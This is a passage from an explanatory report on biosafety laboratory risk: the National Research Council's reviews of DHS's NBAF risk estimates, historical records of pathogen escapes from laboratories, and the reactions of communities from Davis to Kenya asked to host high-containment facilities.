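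Baecher, the 2012 committee's chair, cited the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami disabled several backup systems at once. He said in KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment* that DHS had probably underestimated the risk this way, "possibly by many factors of ten." He added that a technician would make more mistakes during an earthquake, and that DHS had not considered this.

The contractors made a similar simplification for equipment, treating each system as either working perfectly or completely broken. A real filter or sterilizer can become less effective without setting off an alarm. If several systems are slightly worn at the same time, for example because the laboratory has cut its maintenance budget, the virus could get through all of them even though none is completely broken.

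### The Council's verdict in 2012

The National Research Council called the new assessment a substantial improvement on the first. DHS's contractors had used standard methods for complex facilities, explained them more clearly and produced actual numbers. The 2010 committee had been seriously concerned that early building designs left out backup air filters, partly to save money, but the 2012 committee found that the plans appeared to meet international safety standards. It warned readers not to treat flaws in the risk assessment as flaws in the building, and it agreed that the country needed a laboratory of this kind.

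Even so, the committee concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risk. It wrote that such tiny probabilities were inconsistent with most modern, complex industrial systems. It could not reproduce many of the results, and DHS had not shown how much the results would change under other reasonable assumptions.

Some of the errors made the laboratory look more dangerous than it was. Eastern Kansas has few serious earthquakes, yet DHS ranked them as the most likely cause of an escape. The contractors had used the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building like NBAF, which inflated the earthquake hazard by perhaps a factor of 20. They also assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus, ignoring the hardened walls.

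The committee thought DHS had probably underestimated how far an outbreak would spread, how long it would last and therefore what it would cost. DHS had not considered that the disease might become permanently established in the United States. DHS had also assumed that surveillance, vaccines and emergency plans would improve by the time the laboratory opened, which was then expected in 2020, but the committee saw no sign that anyone had committed to providing these improvements. Congress had also asked about safe operation, but DHS had left out its plans for training staff.

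Past accidents offer a rough check on the two estimates. Pendell and colleagues cite 14 known or suspected escapes of foot-and-mouth virus from laboratories worldwide over about 50 years. If every laboratory had the 0.11 percent chance of an escape estimated in 2012, it would take nearly 13,000 laboratories to produce 14 escapes in that time. At the 2010 rate, it would take about 12 laboratories. NBAF should be much safer than those older laboratories, so its own risk is probably well below 70 percent. But the 2012 figure is plausible only if NBAF is enormously safer than they were, and DHS didn't provide the evidence for that.

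### Diseases that infect people

Congress had also asked for the overall risk of the most dangerous pathogens in NBAF's BSL-4 rooms. DHS assessed only work with large animals infected with Nipah or Hendra virus, both of which kill many of the animals and people they infect. According to the National Research Council, DHS said it had based this limit on the 2010 review, but it had misunderstood that review. As a result, its calculation treated all other BSL-4 work as risk-free. DHS also left earthquakes and tornadoes out of the BSL-4 assessment, although it considered them the main danger in the BSL-3 part of the building.

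Several of the numbers were close to meaningless. To estimate how much virus would infect a person or a large animal, the contractors took doses that had killed injected hamsters and scaled them up by body weight. Toxicologists do this with chemicals, but a virus multiplies inside the body, so a small dose can grow. The contractors also averaged the number of animals affected in 14 Nipah outbreaks and got 71,400 per outbreak. That figure doesn't resemble any actual outbreak, because the authorities culled more than a million pigs in the first, in Malaysia, and none in the others.

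Nipah can also pass from person to person, as it has in families and hospitals. Manhattan's hospital had isolation rooms in 2012, but the area had only one infectious disease physician. Both committees worried that local doctors might be unable to recognize or treat an infected worker. For a disease that spreads poorly and can be contained by isolating patients, the major hospital next to Boston's laboratory may matter more than the city's dense population.

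The 2012 committee also warned that Nipah could spread among wild pigs, where it might be virtually impossible to control. It found that DHS had probably understated the BSL-4 risk, but there was too little information to say by how much.

### What DHS and Kansas replied

DHS accepted some criticism early on. It broadened its plan for the 2010 assessment and sent the reviewers a revised economic analysis after meeting them that July. But it stood by its description of the risk as extremely low. Its main reply to the 2010 review was the 2012 assessment. DHS then answered the second committee's questions in writing and supplied more material, but the committee still had doubts.

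Kansas officials defended the project in KCUR's report on the 2012 verdict. Trewyn called the dispute "quibbling over small numbers." He pointed out that the committee thought DHS had overstated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, which made up nearly all of the 0.11 percent, and concluded that the real figure was probably lower.

Trewyn was right about the natural hazards, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Even if earthquakes and tornadoes posed no danger, the true total would exceed 0.11 percent if DHS had underestimated ordinary accidents by a factor of more than about 21. The committee had found individual inputs that were off by factors of 10 or 100, and the contractors had multiplied many inputs together. When KCUR asked how the two kinds of error balanced out, Baecher said, "we don't know."

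If an outbreak costs $9 billion to $50 billion, a 70 percent chance of one over the laboratory's lifetime means an average loss of about $6 billion to $35 billion, several times the $1.14 billion that DHS then expected to spend on the building. With a 0.11 percent chance, the average loss is only $10 million to $55 million. The laboratory might prevent larger losses by helping to stop natural outbreaks, but the case for building it on the mainland is much weaker if the higher risk estimate is right.

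### Which dangers came with the place

The 2010 committee separated the chance of an escape from what would happen afterward. The chance of an escape is mostly the same wherever the laboratory stands, because workers anywhere can tear a glove or skip a shower. The chance that the virus then infects an animal, spreads and does economic damage depends largely on the location.

By that standard Manhattan was a poor choice. The laboratory is within a few miles of feedlots and livestock auctions, and it is near Kansas State's veterinary hospital, which treats large numbers of sick animals. Staff also move between the university's buildings and could carry the virus. GAO had criticized how DHS's first study modeled virus drifting on the wind, so DHS used a better model in 2010. The reviewers agreed with DHS's new finding that cattle close to the laboratory mattered more than virus blown over long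 distances. The region is a hub for livestock from the whole country, and buyers at an auction can truck infected cattle to several states before anyone notices a sick one.

DHS's 2010 model probably missed a lot of this spread. It covered only seven states, followed cattle and pigs but not sheep, goats or deer, and included animal movements only through auctions. It also assumed that officials could find and cull 120 to 720 herds a day, which the reviewers did not believe.

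Tornadoes were a local danger too. The National Research Council noted that in June 2008, six months before DHS named Manhattan as its preferred site, a tornado did an estimated $20 million of damage at Kansas State and destroyed parts of a wind erosion laboratory. DHS could largely reduce this danger by strengthening the building, but it had no comparable way to reduce the danger of having cattle nearby.

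Export bans, however, would follow an outbreak anywhere in the country, as DHS had argued when it chose Kansas. In January 2025 Germany found foot-and-mouth disease in buffalo at a single location, and it spread no further. The UK government cites estimates that the outbreak still cost the German economy €1 billion, including the effect of trade restrictions. Controlling Britain's large outbreak in 2001 cost about £15 billion in today's money, excluding lost trade. Lost exports set a minimum cost wherever the virus escapes, but the remaining cost depends on how far the disease spreads, which depends on where it escapes.

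The risk from the human diseases depends less on the laboratory being in Kansas. An infected worker could travel before falling ill, and the 2012 committee expected any BSL-4 outbreak to become a national problem almost at once. Local conditions would still affect the start of an outbreak. The 2010 committee pointed to the shortage of specialists and to the university's football stadium, where a large crowd might be exposed and then carry a disease home.

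Neither assessment shows whether another site would have been safer. In 2009 GAO criticized DHS for not characterizing how the risk differed between the mainland and an island, but Congress then asked only about the site in Manhattan, Kansas. Despite its problems, the NIH's Boston study did compare three locations.

### Who produced the numbers and who could contest them

Congress ordered both assessments, but DHS hired the contractors who wrote them, so the department that wanted the laboratory was responsible for every official estimate of its danger. The National Research Council's reviewers were independent, but they had four months for each review and could not do a risk assessment of their own.

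Members of the public could comment, including at a meeting the second committee held at Kansas State in January 2012. But neither law required DHS to answer those comments. DHS also left deliberate attacks out of both assessments, so a rancher worried about sabotage had no estimate to dispute. The people with the most to lose were also widely scattered. Pendell and colleagues modeled several kinds of escape from NBAF and found that farm businesses and consumers would bear most of the losses, while the government and other businesses in the region would bear less.

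Congress had to decide whether NBAF was safe enough to build, but it had not set a maximum acceptable risk. Baecher's committee called the decision political and told Congress that the evidence needed to make it well was still missing.

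## How often have pathogens escaped from laboratories, and how far did they spread?

The estimates for Boston and Kansas came mostly from models, but real laboratory accidents date back at least to 1893, when a researcher injected himself with tetanus bacteria, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. Accidents are common, but very few harm anyone outside the building. The known cases are too few and too poorly reported to show how often an escape might start a pandemic.

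### The record used for Boston

For its Boston study, the NIH relied on the virologist Karl Johnson's two reviews of past infections, which Saris summarized in her ruling. At five American BSL-4 facilities, Johnson found no infections in 700,000 hours of work between 1970 and 2009. At three BSL-3 laboratories, one worker fell ill and four others had infections without symptoms in 3.2 million hours between 1982 and 2003. The NIH called these the best data available.

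The BSL-4 record of no infections in 700,000 hours is strong evidence against any rate above about one infection per 233,000 hours, but it can't exclude lower rates. If infections happen at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. When n is 700,000, that happens when r is about 1/233,000.

Suppose 50 people each spend 1,000 hours a year inside a BSL-4 laboratory (these numbers are invented). The entire American record of 700,000 hours would then equal 14 years at that laboratory. That is enough to rule out a rate of one infection a year, but if infections happened once every ten years on average, there would still be a 25 percent chance of seeing none in 14 years. To show with 95 percent confidence that infections happen less than once a century, the laboratory would have to go 300 years without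 one. The NIH's estimate for a hidden needlestick, once in 100 to 10,000 years, fits the record, but so would a rate several times higher.

The BSL-4 record is also only weak evidence that BSL-4 work is safer than BSL-3 work, although the air-supplied suits suggest it should be. The BSL-3 laboratories had one infection per 640,000 hours, including those without symptoms. At that rate, the BSL-4 facilities would have had about a one in three chance of recording no infections.

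Four of the five BSL-3 infections caused no symptoms, so a laboratory that waited for staff to report symptoms would have missed them. The three BSL-3 laboratories belonged to the NIH institute that paid for the Boston building, and nothing shows that they were typical of the hundreds of others in the country.

### How many accidents there are

The best current American figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to report every "release" of a listed pathogen or toxin. A release means that the material exposed a worker or got past a primary barrier such as a safety cabinet, even if it never left the building. The program received 273 reports in 2024, and 231 of the releases exposed workers. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or preventive treatment, and none of them fell ill.

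Only 83 of the reports came from registered laboratories, where about 8,900 people had approval to work with select agents. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that find a dangerous pathogen in a patient's sample. Of the 945 people who needed checks, 876 worked in the unregistered laboratories, which don't normally keep select agents.

The Federal Select Agent Program received 215 release reports in 2023, including one case in which a worker became ill but infected nobody else. For 2004 to 2010, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* lists 639 reports and 11 infections, with no deaths and no spread to other people. The program knows of no illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003.

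It also reports no known deaths among workers in those laboratories, but they don't include every American laboratory. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists two fatal plague infections in the United States. A University of Chicago geneticist died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain that the select agent rules didn't cover.

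Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 309 laboratory infections worldwide, eight of them fatal. One type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, including an outbreak of 109 cases among students and laboratory staff across 38 American states. Some children in their households also fell ill. Only three infections involved Risk Group 4 pathogens, including a fatal case of Ebola. The reviewers blamed procedural mistakes for 69 percent of the 309 infections.

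They also found 16 escapes, although in four of these the pathogen never left the laboratory building. In one of the four, foot-and-mouth disease virus infected six animals inside the Plum Island laboratory in 2004.

#### What the counts miss

These totals depend heavily on how thoroughly people look for infections. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covered only three more years than the earlier review, to 2024, but found 712 infections rather than 309. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. That is probably why the United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in the earlier review, since American laboratories seem unlikely to be so much more dangerous than others.

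Canada has required reports since 2015, so its records give a rough measure of how many infections are missing from published reports. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine accidents that led to infections in those six years. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections in almost 22 years of published reports. The Canadian system therefore recorded about 11 times as many per year. These numbers are small, but if published reports miss a similar share in other countries, the worldwide total for 2000 to 2021 would be in the thousands.

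Even where reporting is mandatory, infections are a small part of reported laboratory accidents. In 2022, Canadian laboratories reported 40 accidents that exposed someone, or 3.8 per 100 licenses, and two suspected infections, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023).

Accidents that cause outbreaks are more likely to be reported than those that give one worker a brief fever, so published lists probably make accidents look rarer and more likely to spread than they are. But an accident that spreads may still be missed if the pathogen is already circulating in the city, because doctors may take a laboratory infection for an ordinary case, and nobody will look for its source.

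### Tularemia at Boston University

Three Boston University researchers caught tularemia in 2004 while the university was seeking permission for its BSL-4 laboratory. Tularemia is a bacterial disease that can kill 30 to 60 percent of untreated patients who inhale it, but it doesn't pass between people. According to the city health department's findings in *Report of Pneumonic Tularemia in Three Boston University Researchers* (Barry, 2005), the researchers were working on a vaccine in a BSL-2 laboratory, with what they believed was a weakened strain never known to have made anyone ill. Their supply from the University of Nebraska also contained a virulent strain, which should be handled with BSL-3 precautions.

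Two of the researchers fell ill in May and the third in September. All recovered with antibiotics, but none of their doctors recognized the disease. The first two couldn't recall any accident or spill. Barry found that safety practices varied widely on their floor. Of 25 people who counted bacterial colonies, only eight always did so inside a safety cabinet, and there were few cabinets. Smith reported in *Biosafety lab cited for three ‘serious’ health violations* that federal workplace inspectors later fined the university and Boston Medical Center $8,100 for three "serious" violations.

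Nobody established how the virulent strain got into the supply. Investigators suspected a batch of rabbit blood used in Nebraska, but none was left there by the time anyone noticed the problem, according to CIDRAP's *Rabbit blood suspected in Boston tularemia cases*.

#### The late disclosure

Fox News' *Boston Univ confirms lab workers fell ill* reported that the university had test results on October 28 showing that the material was contaminated. It stopped the work on November 4 and told state health officials on November 9 and the city the next day. The public did not find out until January 18, 2005. Public hearings on the BSL-4 laboratory were taking place around the time the university told the authorities, and the city's zoning commission approved the project earlier that month, before the news became public. Kittredge's *BU BSL-4 lab faces more scrutiny* reported that some critics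 accused the authorities of holding back the news until the hearings were over.

The city explained the silence by saying that tularemia isn't contagious, so the public was in no danger. That was medically correct, but it didn't justify the silence. People at the hearings were trying to judge whether the university could be trusted with much more dangerous pathogens. The university had unknowingly worked with a virulent strain for months, and three of its staff had fallen ill, which was some of the best evidence those people could have had.

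Miller reported in *NIH OKs embattled Boston biolab* that supporters of the new laboratory called the infections irrelevant because BSL-4 researchers would wear air-supplied suits. Suits would have protected the infected researchers, but nobody wears one to handle a strain they believe is harmless. In 2014, CDC workers similarly handled anthrax bacteria that they wrongly thought were dead, and the agency sent another laboratory a mild influenza virus contaminated with the deadly H5N1 strain. The NIH based its Boston estimates on needlesticks, centrifuge accidents and disasters, none of which resembles such a mix-up.

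### SARS in 2003 and 2004

Health authorities had stopped the SARS epidemic by July 2003. Over the next ten months, workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in their laboratories. The table combines figures from Blacksell and colleagues with a count of the laboratory cases from Garbuglia and colleagues.

| Place | Date | People exposed | Infected in the laboratory | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
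| Singapore | August 2003 | 84 | 1 | 1 |
| Taiwan | December 2003 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| Beijing | April 2004 | 747 | 4 | 11 |

The Singapore patient was a student working on West Nile virus who didn't know the sample also contained the SARS virus. Investigators found poor training, poor records and faulty equipment. The Taiwanese patient worked in a military BSL-4 laboratory, so the clean record the NIH cited for American BSL-4 facilities doesn't hold worldwide. He flew to a conference in Singapore and back around the time he fell ill, but infected nobody.

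In Beijing, a graduate student at the national virology institute caught the virus and traveled home by train to Anhui province, hundreds of miles away. Her mother nursed her there, caught the disease and died. A nurse who had treated the student in Beijing also caught it and infected five more people. Officials isolated the patients and quarantined hundreds of their contacts, and the outbreak ended. The World Health Organization (WHO) said that breaches of safety rules at the institute probably caused the outbreak.

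Of the six laboratory workers, five infected nobody and one started a chain of seven infections. The 13 patients infected an average of about 0.5 other people each, so the outbreaks would have been expected to die out. The spread was limited partly by luck and partly because SARS is easier to contain than influenza. Doctors had also just been through an epidemic and knew what to look for, although those in Beijing still took weeks to recognize the disease.

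The NIH estimated that the Boston laboratory would cause a SARS outbreak of more than a few cases less than once in a million years. If a thousand laboratories that safe had held the virus, such an outbreak would be expected less than once in a thousand years, yet the Beijing outbreak happened within a year of the epidemic's end. Boston's laboratory has better safeguards than the Beijing institute had, and seven infections outside the laboratory might still count as "a few," but the gap is so large that the NIH's estimate was probably too low.

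### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

The 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain began on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the Pirbright laboratories. A government-funded research institute and a private vaccine company shared the site, and both used the strain found in the cattle. Official investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. They couldn't prove which of the two organizations had released it. They also found that people at the site had worried about the drains for years, but the organizations involved had not settled who should maintain and replace them.

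The disease reached eight farms, all within about 15 miles of Pirbright. The government slaughtered the herds and banned the movement of livestock throughout Great Britain, and other countries stopped buying British animals and meat. Officials thought in early September that the outbreak was over, but within days the disease reappeared on another farm. An official review put the total cost at roughly £150 million, and the livestock industry bore about two thirds of it. Sheep farmers in Scotland, hundreds of miles from the nearest infected animal, lost their export market during the season when they usually sell their lambs.

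Most of the financial loss occurred away from the laboratory, although all of the infections were near it. The outbreak stayed small, but it was in a part of England with relatively little livestock. The same leak near the feedlots and auctions around Manhattan, Kansas, could have been much harder to stop.

### Influenza in 1977 and the dispute over COVID-19

An H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union by autumn and spread around the world within about a year. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before H1N1 disappeared in 1957. The illness was usually mild, and an often-repeated estimate of 700,000 deaths worldwide is poorly documented. Descendants of the virus caused seasonal influenza until 2009.

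The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza normally mutates steadily as it passes from person to person, so this one had almost certainly not been circulating in the 27 years since. Someone had most likely kept it in a freezer.

Scientists still disagree about how the 1977 virus got out. It might have escaped from a laboratory by accident, or come from a trial of a live vaccine that was not weakened enough, or from a trial that deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus to test a vaccine. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied at the time that their laboratories were responsible. WHO accepted this in 1978, but relied on the laboratories' own accounts of their work. No investigator has identified a particular laboratory or trial as the source. The 1977 virus is therefore strong evidence that human activity can restart a worldwide epidemic, but much weaker evidence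 about how often laboratory containment fails.

Governments and scientists also disagree about whether COVID-19 began with infected animals or with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, China. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but the group couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information it needed. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely, and the White House endorsed the laboratory-leak explanation that April. The Chinese government denies that the virus leaked from a laboratory.

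### How much of the harm fell on neighbors

Most accidents endanger only the workers, but a release from the site can seriously harm people nearby. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, nearly all of whom lived or worked within a few miles downwind.

Forty years later, a plant in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines used expired disinfectant, and live *Brucella* bacteria drifted into the surrounding area. Health officials counted 10,528 infections among the staff and the community. Brucellosis can cause months of fever and joint pain, but people rarely pass it on. This release accounts for more than 99 percent of the human infections in Blacksell and colleagues' list of escapes. Vaccine plants grow far more bacteria than research laboratories do, so the Boston laboratory's neighbors face much less danger from this kind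 of release.

Blacksell and colleagues list 12 pathogen escapes from laboratory buildings between 2000 and 2021, or about one every two years. Only the Beijing escape clearly started a chain of person-to-person infection, and the person who died was in another province.

If neither the 1977 influenza pandemic nor COVID-19 began with a laboratory escape, no such escape has caused a pandemic in nearly 50 years. By the calculation used for the BSL-4 hours, that record would still be compatible with an average of one such pandemic about every 16 years. If either pandemic did begin with an escape, that accident did much more damage than all the others described here combined, and almost all of its victims lived far from where it started.

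## What happened when other communities were asked to host such a laboratory?

Boston University was one of seven institutions that bid to build the NIH's new BSL-4 laboratories. In Davis, California, residents organized against their university's bid before the NIH made its choice, and the NIH funded laboratories in Boston and Galveston instead. The table compares Davis with three other places.

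| Place | Who proposed the laboratory | What power the community had | What it did | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, California | The University of California, Davis | Little formal say, but the NIH considered local support | The city council opposed the bid | Boston and Galveston |
| Hamilton, Montana | The NIH, for its own campus | Comments and lawsuits under federal law | Opponents sued, then settled for safety terms | It stayed in Hamilton |
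| Galveston, Texas | The University of Texas Medical Branch | Comments under federal law | Welcomed the laboratory | Galveston |
| Musashimurayama, Tokyo | Japan's national infectious disease institute | The government held back while residents objected | Objected for over 30 years | Abroad or nowhere, until 2015 |

### Davis refuses

The university wanted to build a $200 million laboratory on its campus. The city had little formal power to stop it, according to *Is it safe?*, an article in the local newspaper News & Review. But the NIH had indicated it would consider community support, so the council could hurt the bid just by objecting.

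University officials prepared the proposal three months before they told the public about it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Biolab Proposal Splits City, Campus* (2003), an administrator said the university had spent much of that time asking public officials what residents would want to know. Opponents thought the university had hoped to avoid a fight. They feared accidents and secret weapons research, and a monkey's escape from the university's primate center that February added to their worries.

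A city council motion to oppose the laboratory failed 3–2, and on February 5, 2003, the council voted 4–1 to ask for more information. The university submitted its bid five days later. Mayor Susie Boyd then drafted a letter in which she predicted that more information would not change residents' minds and wished the university success in finding "a community where it is welcome," according to UC Davis' *Council considers letter opposing lab*. By early March the council had voted unanimously against the project.

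Support was much stronger outside Davis. The boards of Yolo County, which includes the city, and neighboring Sacramento County endorsed the bid, as did Sacramento's city council and the public health directors of all 58 California counties. It was therefore unclear which community the NIH meant when it promised to consider "community support."

Winters, a small city in the same county as Davis, and Yuba County, farther north, both expressed interest in hosting the laboratory, while West Sacramento said the project did not fit its development plans. The university asked whether the NIH would consider another site. The NIH refused because it regarded a move off campus as a change to the project it was reviewing, according to UC Davis' *NIH will not support lab off campus*.

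Nobody has shown that Davis lost the grant because of the opposition. Brickley's *West coast BSL competition heats up* described Davis as a strong contender and reported that the NIH wanted at least one of the two laboratories on the West Coast. The NIH then chose no West Coast site, which suggests that the opposition may have mattered. But a university in Oregon and bidders in New York, Illinois and Maryland also lost without facing as intense a fight, so Davis might have lost anyway.

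### Hamilton negotiates

Hamilton had 3,705 residents when the NIH announced in January 2002 that it would add BSL-4 space to the Rocky Mountain Laboratories, its research campus there. The surrounding county had 18 people per square mile, while the least densely populated county that already had a BSL-4 laboratory had 627, according to Tucknott's *Rocky Mountain Laboratories* (2006), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with ten opponents.

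The town had argued about the campus before. Scientists there originally studied Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a deadly disease carried by ticks. In 1927 an irrigation district representing 400 landowners sued to stop the state from building the laboratory on their side of the river, where the disease did not occur. A court dismissed the case, but the builders adopted some of the containment measures that worried residents had recommended. They rounded the corners of the rooms so that ticks had fewer places to hide, and surrounded the property with a fence and a moat.

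In 2002 the NIH began with a short environmental assessment. After public comments, it conceded that the assessment was inadequate and prepared a full environmental impact statement. Opponents also won a lawsuit that forced the NIH to release internal documents.

The NIH approved the building in June 2004. In its *Integrated Research Facility Record of Decision* (2004), the agency said there was "essentially no risk to the community" from a release. It had studied only two options in detail, building in Hamilton and not building at all. It took the same approach in Boston a year later. In 2007 the National Research Council advised the NIH to support its choice of site for any high-containment laboratory, urban or rural, with detailed analysis.

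Opponents sued to stop construction in August 2004. The judge ordered mediation, and the two sides settled the next month. Tucknott lists the main terms:

- The laboratory would give local doctors a list of the pathogens it studied.
- The NIH would provide a backup isolation room 75 miles away, for use after an accident.
- Staff would report every safety incident to safety officers inside and outside the laboratory.
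- The laboratory would stop burning nonmedical waste by the fall of 2005.
- Nobody would use the pathogens as biological weapons.

The weapons promise gained the opponents little, because the NIH had already ruled out weapons work. The list of pathogens could be much more useful, because doctors who know what a laboratory keeps are less likely to miss an infection, and doctors had missed Boston University's tularemia cases.

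In return, the opponents gave up their claim that the NIH had broken federal environmental law. The choice was hard because some of them mainly wanted the agency to follow the law and others wanted practical changes. Still, the settlement was probably a good bargain, given how the Boston residents' federal lawsuit ended.

#### Why Hamilton?

Several opponents told Tucknott that one of the released documents, an internal NIH memo, gave Hamilton's remoteness as a reason for choosing it, because an accident there would affect fewer people than one in a big city. One resident concluded that "we are so expendable." The thesis relies on the opponents' descriptions of the memo and does not reproduce its text. In its published decision, the NIH instead cited the staff's unmatched experience with diseases spread by ticks and fleas, and the time and money it would save by building on an existing campus.

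Both explanations could be true. The reasoning in the alleged memo would be sound for a point-source release, but acting on it would still mean asking a small town to accept a danger because the town was small.

The building opened in 2008, nine years before Boston's laboratory received its last permit for BSL-4 work. Residents still have reasons to watch it. In 2026, federal prosecutors charged two of its researchers with smuggling monkeypox virus samples into the country and lying to investigators, according to Mountain Journal.

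### Galveston welcomes the laboratory

The University of Texas Medical Branch was already building a small BSL-4 laboratory in Galveston, a city on a barrier island, when it bid for the larger one. No movement formed against the plan. For *Community at Risk*, the sociologist Beamish spent five years comparing Galveston with Davis and with Roxbury in Boston, and did 100 in-depth interviews.

Beamish found that the three universities had promoted their plans in very similar ways, so he attributed the different reactions to local politics. People in Davis were used to defending their city's control over its own affairs. Roxbury residents had a history of protest against segregation and neglect, and saw the laboratory as another injustice. In Galveston, residents active in public life mostly trusted the city's leaders and saw the laboratory as progress.

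This explanation is plausible, but three places are too few to rule out others. Galveston's medical school was also a major employer, and the city was already getting a BSL-4 laboratory. Beamish's account focuses on residents active in civic debates, so it reveals less about people who stayed quiet. As in Manhattan, Kansas, the lack of organized opposition does not show that everyone agreed.

Galveston welcomed its laboratory warmly, but hurricanes were still the most obvious local danger, so the university designed the building to withstand them. It stands on supports that go 120 feet into the ground, and its laboratories are at least 30 feet above the level of a once-in-a-century flood. It opened in November 2008, two months after Hurricane Ike flooded much of the city.

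### Musashimurayama holds out until 2015

Japan's national infectious disease institute finished a BSL-4 facility in 1981 in Musashimurayama, a city in western Tokyo. Residents objected, and the institute used the building only for work up to BSL-3. A second facility, in Tsukuba, also stayed at BSL-3 because of local opposition. Japan therefore had no working BSL-4 laboratory for more than 30 years, and Japanese scientists who wanted to study live Ebola virus had to do so abroad.

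The West African Ebola epidemic changed the government's priorities. In November 2014 the health minister and the city's mayor agreed to discuss opening the laboratory, and in August 2015 the government designated it the country's first BSL-4 facility. Its stated purpose was to examine samples from suspected Ebola patients and develop treatments.

It is much easier to keep a laboratory out before it is built. The residents had held off BSL-4 work for 34 years but did not stop the laboratory from being built, and once the equipment was in place, the government only had to change policy to use it. Boston's opponents had much the same experience.

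### Saskatoon prepares to open

In Canada, the University of Saskatchewan is upgrading a laboratory in Saskatoon to Containment Level 4, the Canadian name for BSL-4. The university's Vaccine and Infectious Disease Organization (VIDO), which has worked in the province for more than 50 years, runs the laboratory. When the upgraded laboratory opens, it will be Canada's only non-government laboratory at that level. It was not yet operating in September 2026, according to VIDO's *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026).

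Federal agencies must be satisfied that the laboratory meets their safety and security rules before work can begin. Residents can ask questions through a liaison committee, which also includes VIDO representatives, but this gives them no vote. VIDO promises skilled jobs and a faster response to epidemics, and does not say how many residents support the change.

### Kenya and a quarantine center for Americans

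The most violent recent dispute was over a quarantine center, not a laboratory. The Trump administration planned to send Americans exposed to Ebola abroad to a 50-bed center at Laikipia Air Base in central Kenya instead of flying them home. Nobody would have studied or grown the virus there, but the case is relevant because the plan would have put Kenyans at risk for the benefit of another country's citizens.

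Kenyans learned of the plan for a US Ebola quarantine facility in their country from the American press in May 2026, according to allAfrica's *Au pays, le projet de centre de quarantaine pour ressortissants américains* (2026). Kenya's High Court suspended construction on May 28. Two people died in the protests that followed, and the health minister, Aden Duale, said the project would go ahead. King (2026) reports in *US Ebola quarantine facility ordered to halt work amid deadly outbreak* that the court later found Duale in contempt because building work had continued.

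On November 26 Justice Patricia Nyaundi ruled that the government had violated the constitution by allowing construction without public participation. She barred further work and gave the government 45 days to disclose its agreements with the United States. Her decision was about the process rather than the danger. KELIN, a Kenyan health rights group that took part in the case, stresses in its statement *HIGH COURT HALTS U.S.-BACKED EBOLA FACILITY* (2026) that the court did not reject preparations for Ebola. The government might therefore still be able to open the center after a proper consultation.

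A well-run center would probably add little danger for people nearby, because isolation works well against Ebola. Kenya recorded its first nine Ebola cases in October, but all traced back to a Kenyan who had traveled from Congo through Uganda. Even so, the plan would have moved a risk from a rich country with specialized isolation units to one whose health system the plaintiffs described as ill-equipped for an outbreak. In exchange, the United States planned to commit $13.5 million to Kenya's Ebola preparations.

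Duale defended the center by asking where Kenya would treat its own patients "if all counties refuse to host isolation centres." That is a serious objection to giving every locality a veto, but a weaker defense of this project, because the Americans had somewhere else to go. When reporters asked in October whether Kenyans could also use the beds, Duale said the government was waiting for the court, according to ABC News' *US-backed Ebola quarantine center violated constitution, Kenyan court rules* (2026).

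### Did refusing reduce the danger or move it?

A refusal can lower the total risk by ending a project or by moving it somewhere safer. Suppose the chance of a serious escape is *a* at the first site and *b* at the replacement site, and a refusal has a chance *q* of ending the project altogether. Refusing then lowers the total risk only if (1 − *q*)*b* is less than *a*. If an escape is 20 percent more likely at the replacement site, *q* has to be above about 17 percent.

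For Davis, q was close to zero. The NIH had money for two laboratories and six other bidders, so it could build both without Davis. If the opposition affected the result, it moved a laboratory to Boston or Galveston. The NIH's later work on Boston suggests that location only modestly affects the danger from contagious pathogens, so the total danger probably changed little. Davis residents avoided the extra risk of living near a laboratory, but people elsewhere took it on.

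The timing of opposition may have affected the NIH's choice of sites by favoring places where residents had not yet organized. In the year before the award, the Davis newspaper published 237 articles and opinion pieces about the NIH's laboratory plans, and the Boston Globe published 21, by Beamish's count. The Globe covered a whole metropolitan area, so the gap exaggerates the difference in local interest. But opposition in Roxbury grew mostly after the award, when it could no longer influence the NIH's choice.

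Japan is a better example of refusal reducing the danger. Because the country had no working BSL-4 laboratory, some research moved abroad and some presumably never happened. Its scientists also had nowhere in Japan to study live virus from a patient, a problem that became urgent in 2014. Of the four communities in the table, Hamilton is the clearest case of residents improving safety without sending the work elsewhere.

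#### Are willing hosts safer?

One argument for letting willing communities compete is that their laboratories will be safer. Staff who trust their neighbors have less reason to hide an accident, and local doctors and firefighters are more likely to plan with them. Boston University's silence about its tularemia cases shows how a hostile debate can discourage openness. In a review of the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, the National Academies suggested that better community relations would also give residents a way to comment on laboratory practices.

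But a willing host may not ask many questions. Hamilton's safety terms came from people who sued, and Galveston had no organized opposition to demand similar ones. Published accident counts don't separate laboratories with willing neighbors from the rest, so there is no direct test of whether willing hosts are safer. A community that accepts a laboratory but keeps questioning it seems a safer choice than one that simply welcomes it.

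#### Or do they just need the jobs?

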